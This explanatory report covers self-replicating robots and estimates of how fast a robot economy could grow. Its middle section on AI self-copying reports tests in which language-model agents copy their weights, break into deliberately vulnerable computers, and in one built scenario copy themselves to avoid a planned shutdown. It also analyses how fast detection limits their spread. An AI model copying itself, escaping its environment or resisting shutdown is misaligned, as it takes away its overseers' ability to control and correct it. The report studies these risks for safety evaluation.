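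In the test closest to reproduction, a seven-bar robot on a platform lowered its walking stick through a slot, attached it to six bars lying flat below and lifted them until they could close into a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues tried various arrangements over 61 trials. After the last change to the set-up, they got three tetrahedra in ten attempts. The new robot was not a full copy because it had one bar fewer than its helper, though it could in principle have picked up a seventh.

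A person at a keyboard controlled the bars in all the physical experiments. To find out how much the operator contributed, the researchers simulated 2,000 20-minute runs in which the bars moved at random. In 44 percent of the runs, six bars joined into the flat shape that can fold into a tetrahedron, but no run produced a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues conclude that more runs would eventually have produced one, which may be true, but random movement would still be an impractical way to build robots.

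### A copy that buds off

In October 2026 Lipson's laboratory reported a complete copy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Budding*, designed a module from two hollow triangles connected by motorised joints, with a battery and a small computer inside. Three of these modules make a "trilobite", and five make a "seal" with two rear flippers. To copy a seal, the researchers scatter five spare modules around it and proceed as follows:

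1. An operator watches the parent and steers it towards a spare module with three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right.
2. When the parent is close enough, magnets pull the module into place, and the operator judges by eye whether it has attached. The operator repeats this for all five modules.
3. The five new modules, still flat and attached to the parent, fold up into a second seal.
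4. A stored program makes parent and offspring move against each other, which breaks the magnetic connection between them but leaves the other connections intact.

The operator then drove the new seal through several turns to show that it worked. The researchers call this budding because the parent keeps all its original modules. They express this as an index,

*σ* = (original modules in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2*n*,

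where *n* is the number of modules in one robot. For the seal, *σ* is (5 + 5) / 10, or 1. The four-cube stack gave its top cube to the copy. If no other cube changed places, its index was (3 + 3) / 8, or 0.75. The index records where the modules end up and says nothing about who put them there. It would also be 1 if a person had clicked the five spare modules together by hand.

Zhang and colleagues report one success with each body but do not say how often the method fails. The offspring has the same hardware as its parent, but the team has not yet tested whether it can make another copy, so neither body has passed the Fertility Test.

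The 2026 robot gets less help from its surroundings than the cubes of 2005 did, since it carries its own batteries and collects modules from wherever they lie. But it needs an operator, which the cubes did not, and in that respect it seems like a step back. The operator does the seeing and deciding that the cubes' fixed feeding stations made unnecessary.

Better AI could probably replace this operator within a few years. Claude and GPT-6 Astra can already control robot arms from camera pictures, and choosing among three commands should be easier. Their slow responses would matter little because the seal doesn't fall over while it waits. Better steering will not remove the other major limitation, which is that every module arrives finished, with its motors, battery and computer already inside.

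### Inchworms and frog cells

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want robots to build more robots to finish large structures sooner. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes Amira Abdel-Rahman's robots, which look like big inchworms and consist of a few kinds of ready-made parts. A robot connects these parts to make another robot. A program calculates how many robots a job needs and assigns each one to build the structure, a copy of itself or a larger robot.

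Suppose, as a made-up example, that a robot places 10 blocks an hour and takes 10 hours to build a copy of itself. Working alone, it needs 100 hours to place 1,000 blocks. If it builds the copy first, the job takes 60 hours, with 10 spent building the copy and 50 spent placing blocks together. For only 100 blocks, building the copy first would take 15 hours in total, compared with 10 hours alone.

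It is less clear how much of this the robots have done in practice. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025), also from MIT, describes robots that assemble robots as a proposal in Abdel-Rahman's 2022 paper. The inchworm robots in the 2025 paper carry interlocking lattice blocks from a feeder and build metre-scale objects, such as a small bench.

A different route uses living cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took skin-forming stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump into balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls, popularly called xenobots, grow tiny beating hairs and swim. When the researchers put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells, the balls pushed some of the loose cells into piles as they swam. The larger piles became swimming balls within five days. No new balls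 formed in dishes without the original ones.

The researchers then moved the largest offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. In four of five trials the balls reproduced for only one generation, and in the fifth for two, because the offspring got smaller each time until they could no longer swim. A computer program that bred and tested shapes in simulation found that C-shaped parents should do better. The team sculpted such parents by hand, and in three trials they reproduced for two, three and four generations. A fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. The offspring did not inherit the C shape and were ordinary balls, so each new line of descent would need another set of hand-made parents.

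| System | What it copies | What people supply | Who or what controls it | Generations shown | Can the copy copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, 2005 | A stack of four cubes | Finished cubes in set places, power | A stored program | One | In principle, as it has the same cubes and program |
| Truss Links, 2024 | Not a full copy: seven bars help six to form a robot | Finished bars, a slotted platform | A person | None | It would first need a seventh bar |
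| Budding robots, 2026 | A body of three or five modules | Finished modules | A person, then a program for the separation | One | Untested |
| MIT inchworms | An inchworm robot, or a larger one | Ready-made parts | A planning program | No published count | That is the plan |
| Xenobots, 2021 | A ball of frog cells | Living cells, fresh dishes | Nobody steers, but people select and move the offspring | One or two from balls, two to four from C shapes | Yes, until the offspring are too small |

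The xenobots have the strongest claim to replication because their copies were shown to make copies. They are also the furthest from von Neumann's scheme, since nothing in them corresponds to his constructor, copier, controller and description, as Kriegman and colleagues note. Each frog cell already contains its own genes and machinery, much as each of Lipson's cubes contains a motor and the full program. The xenobots' makers don't agree on terminology. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman calls the result a self-replicating robot, while Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it is not a technical term.

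### From five modules to thousands of parts

Most of the complexity of Lipson's robots is inside the modules. Each module of the 2026 seal contains two motors, a battery, a small computer and ten magnets, so the five modules of the offspring contain at least 70 components, not counting gears, frames and wires. People had already assembled the modules, and the parent only attached the five together. This doesn't show that the parent could join 5,000 parts with more practice.

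Identical modules also spare the robot nearly all decisions about parts. If each of *n* places in a machine can take any of *k* kinds of part, choosing the right ones requires

*n* × log₂ *k* bits of information.

For the seal, any module will do, so *k* is 1 and the result is zero. One of UBTech's humanoids has about 2,000 screws of over 50 types, so the result is about 2,000 × log₂ 50, or 11,300 bits. A computer can store that easily, but the robot still has to handle each screw correctly.

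Modules can also be designed to tolerate imprecise placement. Smith and colleagues compare their blocks to Lego bricks, which align themselves so that even an imprecise child can build something precise. A robot can misplace one of their blocks by about half the width of a lattice cell, or roughly three centimetres, and the block will still slide into place. They warn that handling very diverse shapes is much harder to automate. Gears and bearings can't tolerate errors of three centimetres, so someone has to do the precise work before the module reaches the robot.

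Using one module for everything also makes a robot heavy and weak. Every Truss Link carries motors and batteries, even where the structure needs only a stick. Each added bar adds its full weight, but the magnetic joints gain strength more slowly, and joints of more than four bars are prone to fail. Gregory Hornby, who worked on robots for NASA, argued that robots made entirely of one kind of module do not suit real work in space, and recommended a mix of general and specialised modules.

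Lipson's group answers that life uses few kinds of building blocks. Proteins consist of only about 20 kinds of amino acid, though an organism can contain an enormous number of these molecules. This is a good argument for standard parts, but an amino acid is a simple molecule, while a Truss Link is a complete machine with more than $200 worth of materials. Wyder and colleagues hope to build robots from millions of microscopic modules. At today's prices, the materials for a million Truss Links would cost more than $200 million.

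pmokeefe suggested a more practical path on the day the cube paper appeared, which is to start with complicated blocks and gradually replace them with simpler ones. Applied to humanoids, this could begin with a robot that plugs ready-made arms, legs and a battery into a ready-made torso. A company could probably stage such a demonstration well before 2036, but it would prove little about manufacturing unless the robot then learned to assemble the arms, and later the motors, from smaller parts.

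### What the researchers expect

Wyder and colleagues call practical uses "distant but inevitable". They reason that people won't be able to maintain the growing number of complex robots, so robots will have to repair and adapt themselves. They also think that copying the human form is ultimately limiting and that robots should be able to change shape. If they are right, the most capable self-copying machines won't be humanoids.

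"Inevitable" seems too strong. A company could also have specialised machines repair its robots or send broken ones back to a factory, and the paper itself says that cheap modules will need a business case first. The proposed uses have changed little in two decades. In 2005 Lipson suggested space exploration and, as Peter Weiss reported in *Science News*, clearing minefields. Wyder now tells Columbia Engineering, in *Robot Metabolism*, that the first uses will be in disaster recovery or space. Swapping a dead module for a spare will probably become useful sooner than making whole copies, because it takes fewer steps and saves a robot someone has already paid for.

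Michael Levin, one of the xenobot researchers, told Joshua Brown in *Xenobots* that learning to direct groups of cells could help treat injuries, birth defects and cancer. The team simulated xenobots that close tiny electric circuits as they swim and multiply. The number of lights they switched on grew with the square of time, much more slowly than repeated doubling, and even that required an ever-growing supply of fresh cells.

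None of these systems can currently multiply out of control. Lipson told Science News Explores that runaway replication is not an issue as long as people have to make the parts. Xenobots stop reproducing when nobody adds loose cells, and they fall apart after about two weeks. Abdel-Rahman says that her robots follow programmed steps and have no AI.

These assurances depend on limitations that the researchers hope to remove. Lipson says that if robots could one day make their own parts, people would have to make sure that the robots' values match human ones, perhaps by showing them many examples of good behaviour. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objects that no set of guidelines can cover everything a robot will encounter, although he told the magazine that he is not very worried about a takeover. A simpler safeguard would be to keep at least one essential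 part, such as the chips, under human control. This would work even if the robots' values turned out to be wrong, as long as they could not obtain or make the part another way.

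## Tests of whether AI programs can copy themselves

Self-replication has advanced much further in software than in hardware, because a program's copy is a file and many computers that can run it already exist. Lipson's robots, by contrast, can copy themselves only while people supply finished modules. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether AI models can copy themselves without help.

A language model's essential file contains its weights. If each weight takes up two bytes, a model with 15 billion weights fills 30 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in four minutes. By comparison, the NASA team planned a year for one copy of its factory. In von Neumann's scheme, such a program needs little more than the copier, because the computer that receives the file acts as the constructor and turns it into a running system. That computer has already been built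 and the program makes none of its parts, so the program's closure, measured by parts, is zero.

Besides the copying itself, a program that wants to spread unaided has three practical needs:

- access to its own weights, which some developers publish and others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep on guarded servers
- a computer with enough memory and a fast enough processor
- money to rent that computer, or stolen access to it, for as long as the copy runs.

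How much a test proves depends on how many of these the researchers provide.

### Copies in a prepared setting

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made the boldest early claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two models with published weights. They connected each model to an "agent" program, which lets a model issue commands to a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. Then they told the model to copy itself on the computer where it was already running. Llama produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

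In one failed attempt, a system shut down its own model while trying to resolve a technical conflict. In others, Llama left out the running model that a copy needs. The researchers also asked the systems to have their copies make further copies, a software version of the Fertility Test. They report that this worked with both models but give no success rate.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models and to copying onto a second virtual machine on the same server. A trial counted as a success if the model and its agent program both ran on the second machine and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best, from Alibaba and the French company Mistral, each succeeded seven times, and a model small enough to run on a good personal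 computer succeeded three times.

Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that can copy itself in 10 percent of attempts would still fail all ten trials about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some of the other 21 systems could probably copy themselves too. A system that succeeded in seven of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

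The 2024 paper's results cast doubt on its claim that self-replication is "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings". Both models were weaker than the best of their time, and they did a job that competent system administrators do routinely. Success did rise with general ability, which accounted for about half of the differences between the 32 systems. But a copy is only as clever as its original, so although a thousand copies can do more work than one, that doesn't mean they can outthink people.

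The researchers had also done much of the work for the systems, giving each one its own weights, the files needed to start them, the password for the second computer and the order to replicate. They deliberately left some required software off a list, so the system had to notice the gap and fill it. They used models with published weights because a copy of a closed model would still depend on its developer's server and would stop working if the developer switched that server off.

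Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit order. The system was doing an unrelated task when it came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself so that it could pursue its long-term goal. This is more worrying than copying on command, but the researchers built the scenario to make copying useful. In their earlier shutdown test, a person had added the code that ordered the system to replicate.

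### One skill at a time

In 2025 Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of skills that a model would need to spread across the internet. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying onto it and keeping access to it. The Institute gives a model simplified versions of these tasks, such as buying computing time from a cloud provider, instead of asking it to make a complete copy of itself. The models available at the time were not capable enough to replicate on their own.

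AI models have improved quickly on RepliBench. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by the summer of 2025. The Institute adds that success on a simplified task does not guarantee success on the real one, and that models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions. It had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

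The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto a computer and keep their access to it. Much weaker models completed the copying in the Fudan tests, probably because Pan's team had prepared the computer and the files, and nobody was trying to remove the copy afterwards. Differences between agent programs may matter too. Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google had found little ability to replicate because their agent programs did not bring out what the models could do. This is plausible, since the Institute found that the best agent programs in late 2024 raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40 percent.

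### From single skills to sustained replication

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help AI escape human control. Three of the researchers scored each study on whether it measures the right thing, whether it covers all of it and whether the results apply outside the laboratory. They rated both the 2025 Fudan paper and RepliBench reasonable on the first question and doubtful on the other two.

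The Fudan paper and RepliBench differ only in the direction of their evidence, so the review rates the first as making autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and the second as making it "weakly implausible". Under the review's rules, such a tie gives an overall verdict of "speculative". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

The two studies' results are compatible, and together they establish more than the word "speculative" suggests. A system can start a copy of itself on a computer that somebody has prepared and still be unable to obtain a computer itself. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary. More importantly, they note that neither study shows sustained replication, in which a system gets its own resources, escapes detection and keeps adding computers without human help.

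Suppose a system has to obtain its weights, obtain a computer, copy itself and keep its access, and it succeeds at each stage 60 percent of the time. If the stages are independent, it completes all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴). Real conditions would probably lower each figure.

The review covers only systems released up to mid-2025 and does not score the Institute's later results. Those results come from RepliBench itself, so the main evidence against replication has already weakened. Better evidence in favour may be hard to get, because a convincing test would need a program that really spreads across the internet, and no responsible researcher would release one. The evidence could therefore remain officially weak until shortly before somebody releases such a program recklessly or by accident.

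### What newer models do

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published a harder test than Fudan's. The models had to break into other computers, which the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, and install working copies of themselves there. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* gives the success rates.

| Model in control | What it had to install | Success rate |
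|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Alibaba's Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Alibaba's Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

In the test, Claude and GPT installed someone else's model because their own weights are not public, though Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* can give the impression that they copied themselves. Anthropic's model, the strongest in the test, was good at replication in general but could not replicate itself, and it will remain unable to as long as Anthropic keeps the weights secure.

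In one run, the smaller Qwen model spread to four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or less than an hour per copy, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. No robot has produced a comparable chain of copies. But the run may not be typical, because if each copy had one try and a 33 percent chance of success, a chain of three would succeed in only about 4 percent of runs.

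Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared the test computers to "soft jelly". He thinks even a moderately well-monitored company network would be much harder, partly because somebody would notice a 100-gigabyte file moving to each new machine. His objection is strong for large models but weaker for small ones.

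The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports on experiments that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, using poorly secured household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Small models, with fewer than 30 billion weights, could do the individual steps but had trouble completing the whole sequence, the same gap that Uuk and colleagues describe. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and stronger models did complete it, but in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some of the security steps.

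Anthropic predicted that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The date is somewhat doubtful because the prediction extrapolates from easier tests to real devices. Anthropic also competes with the developers of free models and could benefit if governments restricted those models. It expects self-replicating models to spread slowly, which seems right. A model with 30 billion weights needs about 60 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, far more than a smart oven has.

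During 2026, AI agents under test also reached systems outside their test environments. Futurism reports that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos did so. Such cases make it less safe to assume that a capable model will stay where its developers put it, although a model can reach a system without running on it.

### When copies outnumber losses

Whether a program keeps spreading depends on the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. Call this number *R*. If *R* is below 1, the line dies out, and one original leads on average to a total of

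1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

systems, including itself. If *R* is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow until suitable computers run out or people improve their defences. The sum is the same as the one for a factory's parts list, and the threshold is 1 in both cases.

With the 13 percent success rate from the four-stage example, a copy that makes five attempts before its removal has an *R* of 0.65, and the total stays at about three systems. A copy that makes ten attempts has an *R* of 1.3, although the model is no more skilled and has only had twice as long. A low success rate is only partly reassuring because a program can easily try again, so fast detection can matter as much as the model's limitations. Nobody knows the real value of *R* for any AI model, and it can't be calculated from the laboratory tests because nobody in them was searching for the copies.

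### From files to bodies

Software copying helps with one of the four things that closure covers, the machine's instructions. Phase A of the NASA programme includes this step, which was the easy part even in 1980. If making a humanoid takes 400 hours of human work, as in the Liuzhou factory example, and installing its software takes 15 minutes, a robot that took over the installation would replace less than 0.1 percent of the work.

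Software is easy to copy, which is still an advantage for an industry of robots. A company has to train a good controller only once and can then install it in every robot it makes, along with practice notes like those in Apple's tests. The same holds for AI that plans factories or looks for faults. This makes the loose reading of the claim more realistic, because neither the robots nor the AI that directs them would have to relearn each job for every new machine. However, each robot and each extra copy of the planning AI needs processors, and they would compete for chips from the same plants.

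The studies don't show whether a machine can wind a motor or wire another machine's arm, so a headline about AI that replicates itself should hardly change anyone's estimate of when humanoids will do so. The safeguards also don't carry over well. Withholding chips would stop robots from multiplying but would do little against a program that can use computers people already own.

Those computers include the ones inside robots. A program that copied itself into 10,000 existing humanoids would control them all, but there would be no more humanoids than before. That could still be dangerous, and it could happen long before robots can build other robots.

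## The calculation that robots building robots could double within months

If robots could build robots, how fast they multiplied would matter as much as when they started. One million robots that double every year become 32 million in five years. If they double every six months, they become about a billion in the same period.

Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that such growth is possible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe that human labour has always limited industrial growth, because a company can keep buying machines but eventually runs out of people to run them. If AI supplies the skill and robots the labour, this limit disappears. Robots could dig ore, make parts and build factories, and their owners could spend the proceeds on more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an "industrial explosion".

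Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots take over the physical work. Finally, machines far smaller than today's do most of the building. The second stage matches the loose reading of the claim. Davidson and Hadshar expect a whole set of factories to copy itself and doubt that any single robot will. They think many of the first robots may be humanoid but expect more specialised shapes to take over.

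### How a robot earns its price in six months

The best-known estimate of the speed is in a footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse:

1. A manual worker earns $50,000 a year.
2. A robot needs no sleep, holidays or sick leave, so it works about five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.
3. If it works as well as the person, its labour is worth 5 × $50,000, or $250,000 a year.
4. Electricity, computing, maintenance and other upkeep cost $25,000 a year, which leaves $225,000.
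5. The robot costs $100,000, so it earns its price in 100,000 / 225,000 of a year, or 5.3 months.

If the owners spend all of this on new robots, and somebody can supply them, the number of robots doubles in about the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse call their analysis a "soft lower bound" on growth, because outside investors would also put money into such a profitable business.

Davidson and Hadshar start with an annual wage of $40,000 and multiply it by six: by three because a robot could work day and night, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers. Ignoring upkeep, this gives a doubling time of five months. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in six weeks.

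These estimates agree partly because the people who made them know one another's work. Both papers come from the same small organisation, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting another of their methods. All three estimates also assume that robots can do a person's job, which Brooks and others doubt.

The factor of five is close to the maximum. A year has 8,760 hours, so if a person works 1,752 hours a year, a robot that works five times as long has no time left for charging or repairs.

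### Which input matters most

The calculation in general form is

payback time = *P* / (*W* × *h* × *s* − *M*),

where *P* is the robot's price, *W* the yearly wage it replaces, *h* its working hours as a multiple of a person's, *s* its speed compared with a person's, and *M* its yearly upkeep. The table changes the 2025 estimate in one respect at a time, except in the last row.

| What changes | Yearly earnings after upkeep | Payback time |
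|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $225,000 | 5.3 months |
| The robot costs $50,000 | $225,000 | 2.7 months |
| Upkeep doubles to $50,000 | $200,000 | 6 months |
| It works at half a person's speed | $100,000 | 12 months |
| It replaces a Chinese worker who costs $14,000 | $45,000 | 27 months |
| It works only as many hours as a person | $25,000 | 4 years |
| It works a person's hours at half speed | $0 | Never |

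Payback time depends most on how much useful work a robot does in a year, which is its hours times its speed. Halving the price halves the payback time, but halving the work more than doubles it, because upkeep costs stay the same. A robot that costs $90,000 and works at half a person's speed, roughly like UBTech's in early 2026, would still pay for itself in 11 months if it did paid work around the clock at American wages. Few jobs offer that many hours, and wages are much lower in China, where most humanoids work.

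Human help is the cost most likely to make the calculation wrong. Suppose UBTech's robots need a helper on duty at all times, and each helper earns $50,000 a year and looks after five robots at once. Covering every shift for a year takes five helpers for every five robots, which adds $50,000 to each robot's yearly costs and lengthens the payback time from 11 to 22 months. If a helper can manage only two robots, the robots lose money.

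A robot must also last long enough to pay for itself. DonanımHaber's *The Economist yazdı* reports that AgiBot sells its adult-sized A3 for more than $70,000 with an 18-month warranty and gives no clear estimate of when the hardware will fail. If a robot needed 22 months to earn back its price but wore out after 18, it would not earn enough to pay for its replacement.

A breakdown can cost far more than the repair. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, a former product chief at Agility Robotics, explains that a robot with 99 percent reliability is down about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, five hours cost $3 million, over 13 times what the robot in the 2025 estimate earns in a year. Many customers therefore demand 99.99 percent reliability. Even then, the robot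 would be down about three minutes a month, which would cost $360,000 a year if every failure stopped the line. A factory can avoid most of this loss by keeping spare robots or a stock of parts between workstations, but then it has to buy more than one robot for each job.

A humanoid also competes with other machines. The Week's *The robot revolution* describes Stretch, a wheeled robot with suction cups that unloads nearly 600 boxes an hour, almost twice as many as a person. A humanoid that worked at half a person's speed would have to cost about a quarter as much as Stretch to be as good a value for this job. The humanoid could do other jobs too, but only a customer with varied work would pay for that.

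### From payback to doubling

A robot can earn enough to buy another one long before anyone can make it. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. It found that the first component to run out would be the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire current output of reducers, they could build about 500,000 robots a year.

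If each robot earns its price in six months, a stock of 250,000 can pay for 500,000 new ones a year, which uses up all the reducers. Further earnings mostly raise the price of reducers. At that rate, even if no robot wore out, the stock would need two years to grow from 1 million to 2 million and another four to reach 4 million, so growth would no longer be exponential. Reducer makers would expand production, though. Denain and Rivière think it could at least quadruple by 2030, and grow 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly exploded.

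Davidson and Hadshar correct their own five-month figure for a similar reason. The $100,000 price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots double within one year, the new factories have to pay for themselves in that year, so their share of the robot's cost rises tenfold. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, when it now takes one to two years. These corrections lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price, which shortens the estimate to about a year or less.

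Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in a second method, which compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper has billions by mistake). If all that output were new buildings and equipment, it would equal the existing stock in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. However, they call the paper a rough research note and elsewhere give the initial doubling time as "a few years".

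Binder's estimate is the most thorough because it includes the mines, power stations and building firms that a robot industry would need. He uses US government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The industries in a self-expanding economy need each other's goods, so they have to grow together, and von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which they can. For a fully automated economy that reinvests everything, Binder gets a doubling time of about a year, or under two years once he allows for construction delays. If the economy reinvests half its output, the doubling time is 20 months before allowing for those delays.

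Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy around it takes at least eight times as long to double. Robots and chips are a small part of what that economy has to build, so making them ten times as expensive would hardly slow its growth. Falling robot prices therefore also matter less than they seem to. Todd assumes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same rate and calculate that robots would be about 97.5 percent cheaper by the time factories made a billion a year. A $100,000 robot would then cost $2,500, but the power station that supplies it would still take years to build.

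### A million robots a month

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, assumes much faster growth than present production suggests. In its darker ending, superintelligent AI manages special economic zones in the United States and China from 2028, and by the end of that year the zones make a million new robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year without outside supplies, and faster with them.

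Counterpoint expects companies to ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, or about 4,200 a month. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to double nearly eight times in two years, or once every three months. According to Denain and Rivière, it doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, starting from almost nothing.

Some reports make current output look larger than it is. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) states that Agibot "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June. That figure is almost certainly the company's total since its founding, because Counterpoint counted only about 9,700 Agibot shipments in the first half of the year.

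The scenario's number is less extreme because the robots don't all have to be humanoid. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners, and the scenario needs robots that can build factories.

*AI 2027* takes the Second World War as its model, when car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft, and assumes that superintelligence could manage such a conversion about five times as fast. Denain and Rivière calculate that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the war. Two years at that rate would multiply robot output by about eight, but the scenario needs a nearly 240-fold increase. If demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable under ordinary managers by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The scenario reaches 12 million a year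 two years earlier, which would require either superintelligence or a very loose definition of a robot.

### What fast-breeding animals prove

Some animal populations can double much faster. Davidson and Hadshar note that a fruit fly matures in about seven days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 in eight days. Rats can double in about six weeks. Flies have brains, senses and limbs, so it is physically possible for a complicated machine to copy itself within days. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

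Large animals can also multiply quickly. A sow weighs more than a person and can have a litter of about ten when she is a year old. A newborn pair of pigs can therefore become 12 pigs in a year, doubling in less than five months on average. That happens to match the payback estimate for robots.

But flies and pigs get sugars, fats and the amino acids for their proteins ready-made from other organisms, much as Lipson's robots receive finished modules. A farmer who wants twice as many pigs also needs twice as much grain, which takes a season to grow. The doubling time of pigs doesn't account for the fields that supply their feed, and the payback time of a robot likewise doesn't account for the mines that supply its materials.

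Duckweed, a floating plant that MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention, is a better example. It can double in less than two days using little more than light, air, water and dissolved minerals, so it has nearly complete closure. It can do this because every cell contains the machinery to make more cells, at room temperature and mostly from a few common elements. Physics therefore permits such fast copying, but nobody can build motors or chips that way, and industry still has to smelt steel and purify silicon. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggests growing robots from living tissue instead. That might work one day, but it would be a new form of biology, and little of what engineers know about humanoids would apply.

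Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from falling costs. On their most aggressive assumptions, the number of robots would double in less than a second once there were 100 trillion of them. They don't believe this and use animals to set a more sensible limit, but the result shows how unreliable a cost trend becomes over a billionfold increase in production.

*AI 2027* makes the more down-to-earth point that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes. But the plant buys its steel and many of its parts, and, like Ford's River Rouge, it doesn't make its own presses.

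### Energy, permits and wages

Electricity may be the first serious obstacle. In Binder's model of the transition, power generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations are expensive and already make up a large part of the economy. If people choose not to burn more fossil fuel, he expects a doubling time closer to two years than one.

Raw materials should become a problem later. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a hundredfold increase in energy use, supplied by solar panels, would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as all known and estimated deposits contain. Ordinary rock holds far more, as they point out, but only at about 0.006 percent, so each tonne of copper would require nearly 17,000 tonnes of rock, roughly a hundred times as much as in today's mines. Engineers would probably replace most of the copper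 with aluminium before mining ordinary rock. A hundredfold increase is also almost seven doublings away, so copper supply is a weak argument against the first few doublings.

Building permits could delay growth much sooner. A large factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no constraint, according to Denain and Rivière, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a country that waived its permit rules would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would have to follow. Binder makes the same argument about regulation and concludes that "someone would say yes". Their argument is persuasive for countries that already have most of the supply chain, above all China. A smaller country that waived its rules would still need chips and chip-making machines from countries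 that might refuse to sell them.

The payback calculation depends on wages, which competition from robots could lower. If the wage fell from $50,000 to $10,000, a robot would earn only $25,000 a year after upkeep, and the payback time would rise from five months to four years. But robots would also make robots cheaper, and if the price, the upkeep and the wage all fall by the same proportion, the payback time doesn't change. Growth therefore depends on whether robots get cheaper as fast as their work does, and a scarce part such as the reducer could keep their price from falling that fast. Binder avoids the difficulty by measuring physical output instead of money. He also expects the prices of goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and builders, and thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts.

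Demand seems less likely to run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

### How fast robots would spread

Rodney Brooks has argued for years that new machines spread much more slowly than people expect, partly because companies keep equipment they have already paid for. Many factories still rely on a type of industrial computer that dates from the late 1960s.

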